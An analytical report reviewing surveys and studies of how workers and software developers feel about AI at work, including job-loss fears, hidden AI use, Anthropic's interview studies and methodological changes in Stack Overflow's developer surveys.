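Class mattered nearly as much as use. In Britain, 58% of people who identified as working class saw a threat, compared with 32% of those who identified as middle or upper class. The exact size of this gap is doubtful, however. In the same survey, 41% of British women and 34% of men saw a threat, so the overall figure should be 37% or 38%. The class figures give that total only if about one respondent in five identified as working class, which seems low for Britain.

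### Who benefits at work?

Workers with higher incomes are more likely to say AI saves them time. In Ipsos's 2026 survey of 32 countries, 62% of workers said AI had saved them time at work in the past year, including 70% of those with high incomes, 60% with middle incomes and 54% with low incomes. Generation Z workers were also more likely to say so (68%) than baby boomers (46%).

Senior staff also use AI more. Makridis (2026), in *The Organizational Transmission of AI*, followed more than 30,000 American employees on Gallup's panel from 2023 to early 2026, as the share using AI at least several times a week rose from under 10% to over 27%. By the end, the share was above 40% among senior leaders and a little over 20% among staff who managed nobody. It was nearly 46% among people earning at least $180,000 and about 19% among those earning under $48,000. Some of this reflects the work itself,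 since jobs such as hotel cleaning involve few tasks a chatbot can do. Frequent use was about 60% in technology and mathematics, and 15% in hospitality, travel and food.

In Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, based on interviews with Claude users in December 2025, 47% of independent workers described real economic benefits, compared with 14% of employees at institutions. This may be because independent workers gain more from the time they save. An accountant who works for herself can use a spare hour to take on another client, while an employee may simply get more to do. Among employees with a side project, 58% described such benefits. People who start side projects may be unusually enterprising, but the figure suggests that the benefit depends partly on who keeps the proceeds.

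Worry about losing work was fairly even across job categories, so the independent workers' gains don't seem to have made them feel much safer. Freelance creatives had the most balanced experience, with 23% describing economic benefits and 17% describing precarious work. The interviews may overstate how well freelancers are doing, because an illustrator who lost her clients to AI has less reason to keep using Claude.

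### Do users fear for their jobs less, or more?

American workers who use AI at work see a higher risk of losing their jobs to it than those who don't. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, surveyed 25,146 people between December 2024 and March 2026. They asked workers for the probability that they would lose their job to generative AI within two years. The average answer was 25% among people who used it at work and 18% among those who didn't. About half of non-users (53%) put the chance below 5%, compared with 40% of users.

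Fear rose with hours of use. Among workers of similar backgrounds in the same broad occupation, ten more hours of use a week was associated with an estimate 3.2 points higher. The more fearful users were more likely to use AI for programming, mathematics and technology design, while the less fearful more often used it for writing. Hartley and colleagues conclude that people learn from using AI how much of their job it can do. That is plausible, because a programmer who watches AI write a whole feature learns more about her prospects than a manager who has it tidy up his emails. But the study compares different workers, and frightened workers may use AI more to keep up. The fears have also not been borne out so far, since the economists found no statistically significant fall in vacancies or rise in job losses in the occupations most exposed to AI.

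Their respondents came from a commercial online panel, but Gallup's randomly recruited panel shows a similar pattern. Makridis reports in *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do* that people who used AI at least several times a week were more than twice as likely as occasional users to fear that their job would disappear within five years. But in most surveys, only 3% to 4% of all workers thought this very likely.

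The European and American results can both be right, because the questions differ. Exeter asked people to weigh threat against opportunity, while the American questions covered only the threat. A designer could put her chance of losing her job at 25% and still call AI an opportunity, because it brings her new kinds of work. A man named Segal, quoted in Carrier Management (2026), expects AI to "displace most people's employment functions" and has been asking chatbots how to save for retirement. Henley Business School's *New survey finds AI acceptance on the rise* reports the same combination among younger workers. They were more open to AI than their older colleagues, but 44% of Generation Z feared it would replace their role, compared with 36% of all workers.

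### Does use cause approval?

At least three things could explain why users in Exeter's survey felt less threatened. Using AI may make people like it, or people who already like it may be more likely to start using it. Something else, such as a secure job, could make people both more willing to use AI and less afraid of it.

Job security could explain the whole British gap only if its effect were very strong. In a hypothetical workforce, half the workers have secure jobs, and 80% of them use AI and 12% see it as a threat. The other half have insecure jobs, and 20% of them use AI and 57% see it as a threat. If using AI makes no difference to workers' views within either group, 21% of all users and 48% of all non-users will see a threat, the same as in Britain. But the secure workers in this example are four times as likely as the insecure ones to use AI, while in Makridis's data the best-paid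 Americans are only about two and a half times as likely as the worst-paid to be frequent users. Security and income therefore probably explain only part of the gap.

Some people make up their minds about AI before they use it. AllMind's *As AI use increases at work*, a summary of a February 2026 Gallup poll, reports that 46% of non-users preferred to work without AI, and about four in ten cited ethics, privacy or doubts about its usefulness. *Identifying Barriers Hindering the Acceptance of Generative AI as a Work Associate* (Sikorski, Łukasik and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 296 Polish students and found that those who believed more strongly in human uniqueness had less favourable attitudes to AI as a coworker. They probably held that belief before they tried a chatbot.

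A randomised trial can isolate the effect of using AI. *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) reports a July 2023 trial of 1,041 British adults of working age who had ChatGPT accounts, though only 30% used them weekly. All participants had to improve an email about a workplace dispute, judge how persuasive two opposing texts were, and answer questions about a difficult passage. The researchers encouraged a randomly chosen half to use ChatGPT and told the other half not to.

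Afterwards, the ChatGPT group was 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to say that AI would benefit people like them and that it had more benefits than drawbacks. They were also 7 to 10 points less likely to call it a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit it. On average, though, they were no less worried about their own jobs.

That average combines opposite effects in different groups. One question asked whether respondents were likely to lose their job because they lacked technological skills or to someone who had better ones. Among people without a degree, 14% of the ChatGPT group thought so, compared with 6% of the control group. Among women, the figures were 7% and 13%. People without degrees also became more favourable to AI in general, even though the short session seems to have made some of them more anxious about their own prospects.

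The trial is good evidence that using AI can improve attitudes to it, but the researchers measured attitudes only once, straight after a session of about half an hour. They had also designed the tasks to show what ChatGPT could do. The University of St.Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government* points out that few workplaces had properly adopted such tools by mid-2023, and that workers may feel more at risk as companies use the tools more.

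Young Americans have become more familiar with AI each year while their opinion of it has worsened, but this need not contradict the trial, because an effect of that size would barely show up in national polls. Chatbot use among American adults rose by 16 points between 2024 and 2026. If use made each new user 10 points more likely to approve of AI, overall approval would rise by less than two points, far less than the 16-point rise in concern among under-30s in Pew Research Center's surveys. Using AI could therefore have made young people slightly more favourable towards it while something else, such as fear for jobs, worsened their opinion by much more.

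Forbes' *AI Adoption Rising. So Why Is Gen Z Trust Declining* (2026) reports that young users are more optimistic than non-users, but that enthusiasm is fading even among users. Average enthusiasm among users could fall without anyone changing their mind if keen students try AI first and reluctant classmates follow. But that can't explain the fall among young adults as a whole, because that group includes both users and non-users.

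### Following the same people

Surveys that return to the same people avoid this problem. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) followed 114 people for over a year. They came to feel more dependent on AI, while their average positive attitude score fell from 3.84 to 3.65 and their average negative score from 3.45 to 3.17. They had moved towards indifference, but a single question weighing good against bad might have shown them warming to AI, because the negative score fell further. AI may have become ordinary to them, but without a comparison group it isn't clear that using it caused the change.

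Even these studies can mislead if critics drop out. *From Prefabricated Content to Situated Generation* (2026) describes four rounds of interviews with museum staff between 2023 and 2026, during which the group shrank from 23 people to 19. The only two collection researchers left before the 2025 round, and one had been among the strongest opponents of AI. The remaining staff sounded less resistant, perhaps partly because this critic had left.

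First experiences may change opinions more than later ones. In *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026), 12 of 22 participants said that using AI during the study had affected their view of it. These participants had generally used it less beforehand than those who reported no change. If this holds more widely, the effect of use on attitudes would shrink as more people try AI.

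### Writers who see AI as a rival, a collaborator or both

Regular users can welcome AI and still compete with it. For *Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI* (2026), Varanasi, Nov and Wiesenfeld surveyed 403 Americans who write for a living, including journalists, copywriters and technical writers. Respondents used seven-point scales to rate statements such as "I consider Generative AI to be a rival at work" and "To achieve positive results in work, I must collaborate with Generative AI". They also rated their productivity, their job satisfaction, how far they had reshaped their tasks, and whether they now put more or less effort into 21 professional skills.

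The researchers sorted the writers into four groups. The table shows how many points higher each group scored than the writers who were low on both rivalry and collaboration. A dash means the difference was not statistically significant.

| Group | Writers | Reshaping tasks | Effort on skills | Productivity | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low rivalry, low collaboration | 65 | baseline | baseline | baseline | baseline |
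| Low rivalry, high collaboration | 108 | +0.65 | – | +0.75 | +0.44 |
| High rivalry, low collaboration | 84 | – | – | – | – |
| High rivalry, high collaboration | 146 | +0.87 | +0.49 | +0.46 | – |

Writers who saw AI only as a collaborator reported the highest productivity and satisfaction. Those who saw it as both a collaborator and a rival put more effort into their skills but were no more satisfied than the baseline group. Writers who saw it only as a rival showed no measurable gains. They used AI least and rated its abilities lowest, but had more experience of it than the baseline group, so they weren't rejecting something unfamiliar. Many were poets and authors, and this group had the largest share of self-employed people. That fits Anthropic's finding about freelance creatives better than its broader contrast between independent workers and employees.

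The group that saw AI as both is the largest, but this doesn't show that most writers feel that way, because Varanasi and colleagues deliberately recruited people with positive and negative views through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Three groups fitted the data slightly better than four, but the researchers kept four to match their theory.

The researchers recommend high levels of both rivalry and collaboration. However, anyone inclined to agree with every statement would score high on rivalry, collaboration and most of the outcomes. The survey also took place at one point in time, so it cannot show whether collaborating with AI makes writers more productive or productive writers find it easier to collaborate with AI. According to the abstract, collaboration also comes "at the cost of long-term skill deterioration", but the survey measured effort rather than skill,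 and writers who collaborated more did not report less effort.

### Required use and barriers at work

Many workers have little say in whether they use AI. One copywriter in the same survey, on contract to an agency that required it, said that using it took some of the "spark" out of the process. Writers' views of AI also varied with their employers' policies. Among those who saw it as both rival and collaborator, 59% worked where policy encouraged its use. Active discouragement was most common among those who saw it only as a rival, at 23%. Policy may shape attitudes, or writers may choose employers who share theirs.

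When employers adopt AI, workers seem to see benefits but also to worry more about losing their jobs. Gallup found in early 2026 that 65% of employees at organisations introducing AI thought it had improved their productivity. At organisations that had adopted it, 23% expected to lose their job to AI or automation within five years, compared with 18% of all employees.

How an employer introduces AI may matter more than how often people use it. In Makridis's data, employees who said their organisation had a clear AI strategy were about 27 points more likely to be frequent users. Frequent use without a clear strategy was associated with more burnout, and among people who had changed jobs, a clear strategy offset most of that difference. The link between using AI and fearing for one's job was also much weaker among frequent users who felt respected at work, even when Makridis tracked the same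 workers over time. He works for Gallup, which sells management advice and so has an interest in this conclusion. A clear strategy could also leave staff to choose whether to use AI, so it isn't the same as compulsion.

*Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening* (2025) examined choice more directly. Participants imagined either asking for help or receiving it unasked, from a colleague or from ChatGPT, and rated statements such as "This helper makes me question my competence". According to the paper, unrequested help can backfire. But an imagined pop-up message is much milder than an order from a manager, so the experiments provide little evidence about how people react to compulsory use.

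Workers who use AI willingly and often still have many complaints. For *Context Collapse*, Moss, Watkins and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 professionals in the United States and Canada, including a radiologist, an accountant and an animator. The researchers, some of whom worked at the chipmaker Intel, set out to study barriers to adoption but chose people who already used AI frequently. They therefore learned about the problems that remain after adoption rather than those that keep people away.

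One problem they describe is "context rot", which happens when a system's stored information goes out of date. A biologist had told ChatGPT that a certain technique suited a particular experiment, and it kept recommending that technique when asked for new ideas. Another is "context collapse", which happens when a system mixes up situations that a person would keep apart. The radiologist asked about a middle-aged man and got answers about children's diseases. Users dealt with such problems by keeping separate conversations for each project, correcting the system, or asking only for rough drafts, all of which took extra work. The radiologist still used chatbots when he was stuck on a diagnosis, but checked their suggestions in a medical reference tool before relying on them.

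## What mixed feelings do professionals report about AI at work?

At least four in ten of the 1,250 professionals in one interview study said that AI saved them time and also felt anxious about what it would do to their future. Anthropic (2025) had its chatbot Claude interview each of them for 10 to 15 minutes. The sample included 1,000 people from a wide range of occupations, 125 scientists and 125 creative workers. The company found them through crowdwork platforms, websites where people do small paid tasks, though all of them had another main job. Claude drafted the questions, researchers edited them, and an AI tool then looked for recurring themes in the transcripts.

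Among the 1,000 general workers, 86% said in a questionnaire that AI saved them time, and 65% said they were satisfied with its role in their work. In the interviews, 55% expressed anxiety about how AI would affect their future. At least 41% therefore reported both saving time and feeling anxious, and at least 20% reported both satisfaction and anxiety.

These workers may have been more divided about the security of their jobs. Some 55% were anxious and 41% felt secure, which adds up to less than 100%, so the two groups may not overlap. An interpreter who expected AI to replace most interpreters was "already preparing for a career switch", while an office assistant compared AI to the typewriter and the computer. Only 8% were anxious without a clear plan for dealing with it. A quarter of the anxious workers limited their use of AI, including an educator who always wrote lesson plans without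 it, and another quarter took on new duties or more specialised work.

Among scientists, 91% wanted more help from AI in their research, but a lack of trust in its reliability was the main barrier in 79% of the interviews. Few feared for their jobs. A microbiologist described an experiment that depended on recognising exact colours in the cells, which people have to see for themselves and seldom write down. In Morris's terms, the scientists mostly doubted that AI was effective, while many of the anxious workers in the general sample worried because they expected it to work.

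### Why workers' accounts differ from chat records

Most participants (65%) described AI's main role in their work as augmentation, or working with them on a task. The other 35% described it as automation, or doing the task itself. Anthropic's records of conversations with Claude suggest a more even split, with 47% of tasks classified as augmentation and 49% as automation.

The two results can differ because one counts people and the other counts tasks. In an imaginary office, two employees each ask Claude to comment on one report each day, and a third has it write four product descriptions each day. Two thirds of the employees use AI mainly for augmentation, but two thirds of the tasks are automation.

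The studies also cover different people, and some participants may use other chatbots for different work. Chat records leave out what people do after the conversation ends. If a charity worker has Claude draft an appeal and then rewrites half of it, they have worked with AI, but the record shows only the request and the draft. Anthropic mentions these possibilities and adds that people may see their use as more collaborative than it is. People have a motive to see it that way, since "I use it to test my ideas" sounds better than "it writes my reports". To find out how much people exaggerate, researchers would need to compare each person's account with their chats.

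### Hiding AI use from colleagues

In the general sample, 69% of workers mentioned the social stigma of using AI at work, though they may not all have experienced it. A salesperson, for example, reported that colleagues thought less of people who sent them AI-written emails. Some participants hid their use. One fact-checker "just said nothing" when a colleague said they hated AI. Silence like this can make a workplace seem more hostile to AI than it is, because colleagues hear mainly from people who dislike it.

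The transcripts are public, and *The Fabricated Front* (Van Nuenen, Sachdeva and Chopra, 2026) uses them to study what AI lets workers conceal. The researchers, from the University of California, Berkeley, had a language model code each transcript for five things that AI can obscure. Two concern identity: whether a text sounds like the person who sent it, and whether that person can vouch for what it says. The other three concern labour: how unsure the worker was, how closely they paid attention, and how much effort they put in.

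Workers often tried to keep AI from obscuring their identity. Van Nuenen and colleagues counted 344 cases of this and 464 in which workers let it happen. For labour, they counted only 50 cases of resistance and 822 in which workers let AI obscure it. They suggest that this is partly because identity is easier to check. Readers can look for telltale punctuation and run texts through AI detectors, but no software can detect missing effort. One technical writer's clients all wanted AI used, as long as detectors couldn't identify it. Another worker removed words they wouldn't naturally use and sometimes added a grammatical error so that colleagues would know they were human.

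An early years educator gave an AI examples of their own observations of children so that it could write new ones for parents in the same style. The educator doesn't tell colleagues about this, and now worries that "someone will notice the difference in quality" if an observation is written without the AI.

The figure of 822 probably overstates how much workers deliberately hide. The researchers counted people as obscuring their uncertainty if AI dealt with it for them, whether or not they meant to hide anything. Someone who asks a chatbot how to fix a spreadsheet may simply find it quicker than asking a colleague. Participants explicitly mentioned hiding uncertainty in only 11% of the transcripts where the model found it. Two people who checked 50 transcripts agreed with about 85% of the model's judgements overall, but much less often with those on whether workers could vouch for their work.

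Some workers also hide their AI use, but only from certain people. A software developer said that developers shared AI tools freely with each other but "completely hide it from management and our product people". The developer finished one task in 16 minutes, didn't tell the employer and took the rest of the day off. A medical student asked an AI the questions they were "too nervous to ask in real life", and checked their assessments with it before presenting them to a senior doctor. The developer doesn't sound torn about AI, so hiding it isn't necessarily a sign of mixed feelings.

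Hiding AI use can also backfire without the worker finding out. The owner of a small handyman business realised that its graphic designer was using AI for her work. The owner now writes requests to her as if they were prompts for the AI, and thinks the business "ought to just skip the middleman".

### One set of transcripts, two headlines

A reanalysis of the 1,250 interviews gave a much gloomier impression than Anthropic's own analysis, which reported that people felt optimistic about AI's role in their work and that most topics drew positive sentiments. In December 2025, jp8585, a pseudonymous user of the technology forum Hacker News, reported in *We ran Anthropic’s interviews through structured LLM analysis* that 85.7% of participants had unresolved tensions, such as between efficiency and quality or between convenience and skill. The reanalysis, which the post links to on the website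 Playbook Atlas, also relied on a language model to read the transcripts.

Both headlines can be true because Anthropic's is about topics and the other is about people. Suppose an accountant praises AI's help with emails, spreadsheets and research but fears that her skills are fading. Three of her four topics are positive, and she has one unresolved tension. If every participant were like her, 75% of topics would be positive and 100% of people would have an unresolved tension.

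The 85.7% figure also depends on what counts as a tension. Many people accept slightly lower quality to save time and may not feel torn about it. Bao and colleagues counted people as ambivalent only if they saw both high risks and high benefits, and found far fewer with mixed feelings, even among AI scientists.

The reanalysis is a useful reminder that "optimistic" can describe people who also have serious worries, but Anthropic had already reported the stigma and anxiety in its own post, which one Hacker News reader called "very sober". Another reader complained that jp8585's introduction read as if an AI had written it, and that this made it impossible to tell what jp8585 thought of the results. jp8585 was clearer in later replies, writing that "People are absolutely torn" and that these tools brought both an incredible feeling and a sense of dread.

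### Five benefits and their matching harms

For *What 81,000 people want from AI*, Anthropic invited everyone with an established personal Claude account to an interview during one week in December 2025. 80,508 people took part, from 159 countries and in 70 languages. Claude asked them what they would have AI do for them if they could wave a magic wand, whether AI had ever taken a step towards that vision, and whether AI could develop in ways contrary to their vision or values.

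Claude also classified the answers. It looked for five benefits, each paired with a harm that can come from the same ability, and judged whether people had seen each benefit or harm themselves or only expected it.

| Benefit | Seen | Expected | Matching harm | Seen | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | 30% | 3% | Declining ability to think | 8% | 9% |
| Better decisions | 19% | 3% | Unreliable answers | 29% | 8% |
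| Emotional support | 13% | 3% | Emotional dependence | 5% | 7% |
| Saved time | 37% | 13% | Time lost to checking or extra work | 17% | 1% |
| Economic gains | 19% | 9% | Economic displacement | 4% | 14% |

Most people who mentioned a benefit had seen it, but whether people had seen the harms they mentioned depended on the harm. The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want* describes the benefits as lived experience and the harms as mostly hypothetical, except for unreliable answers. Lost time is an even clearer exception, because people who had seen it accounted for 17 of its 18 percentage points. A freelance software engineer in France said AI hadn't changed how much they rested: "You just have to run faster and faster to stay in place."

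Respondents had mostly seen harms that appear within a day's work, such as a wrong answer or a longer list of tasks. They were more likely to expect slower harms, such as losing a skill or a job, without having seen them. A lawyer in Israel who saved time by having AI review contracts asked, "am I losing my ability to read by myself?" Seeing a harm included watching it happen to others, so the 8% who had seen a decline in the ability to think include people, such as teachers, who were probably describing their students.

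Anthropic also measured how often the same person raised both sides of a pair. For emotional support, 16% of respondents raised the benefit, 12% raised the harm of dependence, and 22% raised at least one, so about 6% must have raised both. More than a third of the people who valued emotional support therefore also worried about dependence, about three times the 12% rate among all respondents.

This ratio ranged from 1.6 to 3 across the five pairs. The Next Web also gives a ratio of 3 for learning, but Anthropic's figure of 3 is for emotional support.

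The link seems to be stronger when people describe their own experience. The commentary *What do you want from AI?* cites the study's appendix, which gives an average correlation of 0.20 between benefits and harms that people had experienced, and 0.07 between those they only anticipated. A correlation of 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one. The commentary concludes that people learn about AI's downsides by using it. That may be true, but people who use AI for hours every day will also have had more good and bad experiences with it.

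### Economic hopes and fears

Of the five pairs, economic hopes and fears were the least closely linked, with a correlation of 0.16 against an average of 0.25. Together with the shares in the table, this implies that about 8% of respondents raised both, about 1.6 times as many as expected by chance. Anthropic explains the weak link by saying that different people have the hopes and the fears, since independent workers reported far more of the gains but worry about displacement was fairly even across types of job.

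A later analysis of the same interviews makes the economic divide look less clear. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) examined threats to respondents' own jobs rather than job displacement in general. People in the quarter of occupations where Claude does the largest share of tasks were three times as likely to mention such a threat as people in the bottom quarter. One software engineer was "pretty much 24/7 concerned" about losing their job.

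The people whose work AI had sped up most were more worried about their jobs than those with smaller gains. This fits the American finding that fear of job loss rises with hours of AI use. A programmer who finishes a week's work in a day has good reason to be pleased, but also to worry about her job if her employer doesn't need five times as much software.

People whom AI had slowed down were also worried about their livelihoods. Some were writers and artists who found AI too rigid for their own work but still expected it to make paid work harder to find.

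Among respondents who said who gained from their higher productivity, 80% of senior professionals named themselves, compared with 60% of people early in their careers. Early-career respondents were also much more likely to fear being displaced by AI. These comparisons are uncertain because Claude had to infer career stage from passing remarks and could do so for only about half of the respondents.

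### Do hope and alarm divide people into camps?

Anthropic concludes that each person feels a tension between hope and alarm, and that people don't divide into a hopeful camp and a fearful one. The ratios support the second conclusion. For all five pairs, people who raised the benefit were more likely than others to raise the matching harm, whereas if respondents had divided into camps, those people would have been less likely to raise it.

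Only about a quarter of the people who raised either side of the emotional pair raised both, and for the economic pair it was about a fifth. Overall, 67% of respondents were positive about AI, and about 11% had no concerns. The analysis counted whether people discussed a benefit or harm, not how large they thought it was, so an enthusiast with a small worry could count as having a tension.

Some of the link may come from what people choose to talk about. Someone who confides in a chatbot has more reason than most to think about both emotional support and emotional dependence. Talkative people also bring up more topics overall. Comparing the matched pairs with mismatched ones, such as emotional support and job loss, would show how much of the link talkativeness could explain.

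The sample is the most serious problem. Anthropic acknowledges that its respondents were active users who had found AI valuable enough to keep using. If half of a country's workers used AI with mixed feelings and the other half refused to use it, a study of users alone would not detect the two camps.

Anthropic also surveyed a broader sample of 51,993 Americans, recruited through YouGov in November and December 2025 and weighted to match the census. When they picked their top three hopes for AI from a list, 48% chose curing disease, more than any other option. Claude's users most often wanted to do better at work (19%), and only 9% mainly wanted AI to solve society's problems. The questions explain some of the difference, since the users were asked what AI could do "for you". But the two groups may also want different things from AI, so the users' fears may not be typical either.

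The order and wording of the questions could also have created some of the overlap. Everyone described a hope before Claude asked about concerns, and the question about concerns referred back to that hope. For example, someone who had just wished for a patient companion might then mention dependence.

Claude sometimes introduced the idea of a tension itself. A visual-effects artist published their own transcript as *Interview with Claude* (2025). The artist wanted an assistant to handle planning and errands, and had used AI to start an urgent job from a phone during a flight. But the artist planned to leave the field because AI video tools had taken so much of their paid work. Claude asked how the artist reconciled these hopes and harms, and the artist replied, "I don't try to reconcile them." The artist had clearly described both before Claude asked, but a classifier might pick up the idea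 of a tension from Claude's question.

Anthropic replies that if the structure of the interview had caused the overlap, the ratios should have been roughly the same for every pair and every group of people. But the ratios could differ even if the interview had influenced every pair equally, because a ratio partly depends on how common the benefit is. Half of all respondents mentioned saved time, so even if everyone who complained of lost time had also mentioned saved time, the ratio would have been 2. Emotional support came up in 16% of interviews, so its ratio could have reached about 6.

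Anthropic's other reply is more convincing. Claude had asked what might be contrary to people's visions, so those who wanted emotional support could have worried about not getting it. They worried more about getting it and becoming dependent, which suggests the concern was their own.

Another concern is that Claude both conducted the interviews and classified the answers. Anthropic acknowledges in its economic analysis that Claude's inferences could be wrong and that structured surveys should confirm the findings. Using a machine also doesn't remove the interviewer's influence on the answers. *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026), which drew on follow-up sessions with 15 participants, found that bot-led interviews shift that influence in subtle ways. Some people may be too polite to criticise AI to an AI, while others may be franker with it. In Anthropic's smaller study, workers told Claude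 about AI use that they hid from their managers.

### What workers told human interviewers

Human interviewers also hear mixed accounts, partly because they ask for them. Moss and colleagues asked their 15 professionals about their most frustrating interaction with AI, their most delightful or surprising one, and anything they would never use it for. All 15 also shared their screens or demonstrated how they used AI, 11 of them without being asked. This let the researchers see some of the prompting and correcting that a participant might forget or play down, which Anthropic's interviews couldn't show.

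Most people in these studies could choose when to use a chatbot. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) draws on interviews with workers in healthcare, finance and management, and compares workplaces by how large a role AI played in decisions. Workers described getting results they couldn't explain and using trial and error to get different ones. Some couldn't override or correct the system. If a workplace treats an AI's recommendations as the default, an employee who disagrees with one has to work around it and can't just delete it, as a copywriter could with a chatbot's draft.

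## Why do software developers disagree about AI coding tools?

Software developers use AI more than most workers, and the question-and-answer website Stack Overflow has asked them every year since 2023 what they think of it. The results seem to show growing disappointment. Stack Overflow (2023) reported that 77% of developers had a favourable view of AI tools. That share fell to 72% in 2024 and 60% in 2025, while use of the tools nearly doubled. Favourable views recovered slightly in 2026.

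| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI tools | 44% | 62% | 79% | 83% |
| Have a favourable view of using them | 77% | 72% | 60% | 62% |

In Stack Overflow's surveys, the share of developers with an unfavourable view of AI tools rose from 6% in 2024 to 20% in 2025 and 22% in 2026. But Stack Overflow changed both the question and who it asked, which could account for most of the apparent rise in 2025.

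### Did developers turn against AI?

In 2024 Stack Overflow seems to have asked developers about their attitudes to AI tools only if they used them or planned to. Its *2024 Developer Survey* (2024) lists 60,907 answers to the question about use. About 46,000 of those people used AI tools or planned to, and 45,873 people answered the question about attitudes. In 2025 the two questions drew almost equal numbers of answers, 33,662 and 33,412 (Stack Overflow, 2025). The 2025 result therefore includes the 16% of developers who had no plans to use AI, few of whom can have had a favourable view of using it.

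If none of the refusers had favourable views, the favourable share among everyone else in 2025 was 71%, almost the same as in 2024. Adding refusers to the 2024 result on the same assumption would lower it from 72% to 54%, which would mean that favourable views rose in 2025. If a few refusers were favourable, the share among everyone else fell slightly, but by much less than 12 points.

The recovery in 2026 is just as uncertain and may hide a fall. The trust question in Stack Overflow (2026) included an answer for people who don't use AI. Only 74 of 14,304 respondents chose it, although 17% of those who answered the question about use had no AI tools at work. Non-users evidently skipped the trust question or never saw it. The question about attitudes drew nearly the same number of answers, so the 62% favourable share presumably describes users. In 2025, the favourable share among users was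 between 60% and 76%, probably towards the upper end. Opinion among users may therefore have dropped in 2026, a year after the fall that Stack Overflow publicised. If it did, the reason may be that more reluctant developers had started using AI, rather than that existing users had changed their minds.

The questions changed too. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that Stack Overflow used to ask about AI tools "in your development process". In 2026 it asked about AI tools or agents "in your role at work" and listed types to tick. A developer who uses a chatbot only for emails would count as a user under the new wording but perhaps not under the old one. Stack Overflow also replaced the answer "favourable" with "somewhat favourable". The share choosing "very favourable" rose from 23% to 32%, possibly because some people found "somewhat"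 too weak.

Stack Overflow recruits survey respondents mainly through its own website, blog and email list, so it may increasingly miss AI enthusiasts. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 64% of respondents said they visited the site less for simple questions. The developers who have switched most completely to chatbots have the least reason to visit and see an invitation to the survey. Responses fell from about 90,000 in 2023 to 30,903 in 2026.

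The State of Web Dev AI survey of 7,258 web developers in 2026 probably has the opposite bias. Its organisers warn that developers who already use and care about AI are more likely to respond, according to the summary in beSpacific's *State of Web Dev AI survey* (2026). Respondents said that AI generated 56% of their code on average, up from 28% a year earlier (Askayo, *The Hype Meets the Data*, 2026), and 27% relied on AI for at least 90% of their work (CyberMaterial, *Web devs fear AI job displacement*). These figures are probably too high for web developers in general, but self-selection alone can't easily explain a doubling within a year.

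### Why is the 2025 trust figure both 33% and 29%?

Stack Overflow has published three figures for the share of developers who trusted the accuracy of AI output in 2025. Its tables give a total of 33%, made up of 3.1% who highly trusted it and 29.6% who somewhat trusted it. Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) reports a fall in trust from 40% to 29%, which seems to count only people who answered "somewhat trust", since 40.3% gave that answer in 2024. With both answers included, trust fell from 43% to 33%. The 2026 results page gives the 2025 figure as 31%, with no explanation.

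The size of the fall matters more than which of these numbers is right, but it has the same weakness as the fall in favourable views. About as many people answered the trust question in 2024 as used AI tools, whereas nearly everyone answered it in 2025. If only users trusted AI's accuracy in 2025, 42% of them did, one point below 2024. Distrust among everyone who answered rose from 30% to 46%, but if every non-user distrusted AI's accuracy in 2025, only 31% of users did, about the same as the year before. Some non-users must have been neutral, so distrust among users probably grew, but by much less than 16 points.

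Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) attributes part of the change to a neutral answer option introduced in 2025, but the 2024 survey already had one, which 27% of respondents chose.

Another question in the same surveys supports the idea that users' opinions barely changed. In 2024, 36% of respondents said AI handled complex tasks very well or fairly well. In 2025 the figure was 30%, but that survey added an answer for people who didn't use AI for such tasks or didn't know. Excluding those people, the 2025 figure is still 36%, and the share who thought AI was bad at complex tasks rose from 43% to 48%.

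The 2026 trust question had entirely new answers, each with a condition attached.

| How far developers trusted AI's output in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| For many tasks, including important work decisions | 7% |
| For many tasks, but not important decisions | 16% |
| When they can easily verify it | 48% |
| For low-risk tasks only | 16% |
| Not for most tasks | 12% |

Stack Overflow adds up the first four answers and reports that 87% had some trust in AI's output, "a huge increase from 31% last year". But a developer who somewhat distrusted AI in 2025 could have chosen "when I can easily verify the output" in 2026 without becoming any more trusting, because people also check the output of tools they distrust.

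Stack Overflow also has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells access to answers that people have checked. Its chief executive responded to the 2025 results by recommending a "trusted human intelligence layer". This interest may help explain why the company publicised a collapse in trust without mentioning that it had started asking non-users, though it doesn't make the data false.

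### Why do developers use tools they distrust?

Many developers use AI tools and distrust them. In 2025, 79% used AI tools and 46% distrusted the tools' accuracy, so at least 24% did both.

The most common complaint in 2025, from 66% of respondents, was about answers that were "almost right, but not quite", and 45% said that debugging AI-generated code took more time. Code that fails to run does little harm because the developer notices immediately, but an error that charges some customers twice may go unnoticed for weeks.

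Small differences in how often AI-written code is subtly wrong can decide whether a tool is worth using. Suppose a piece of code takes 40 minutes to write by hand. With AI, the developer spends 5 minutes asking for it and 10 minutes checking it, but when the code is subtly wrong, she spends another hour finding and fixing the mistake. If that happens a quarter of the time, she averages 30 minutes, which is faster than writing by hand, but if it happens half the time, she averages 45 minutes, which is slower. A developer building a simple website may see fewer of these mistakes than one maintaining a bank's payment system, so both could describe the same tool accurately and reach opposite conclusions.

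Developers may also have little choice about using AI tools. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports a smaller survey from April 2026 about agents, AI systems that carry out a series of steps with little supervision. The share of respondents using them daily had risen from 14% to 37% in less than a year. It was 50% among senior executives and 40% among developers, and Stack Overflow thinks executives' support is driving adoption. If managers expect everyone to use agents, adoption can spread quickly among people who would rather not use them.

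More frequent users trust AI more, but not by much. Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026), based on almost 900 people, found that 38% of daily users and 47% of weekly users called a lack of trust a barrier to learning with AI. In the main 2026 survey, 71% of daily users had a favourable view of AI, compared with 62% overall. As with other workers, this may be because people who like AI use it more.

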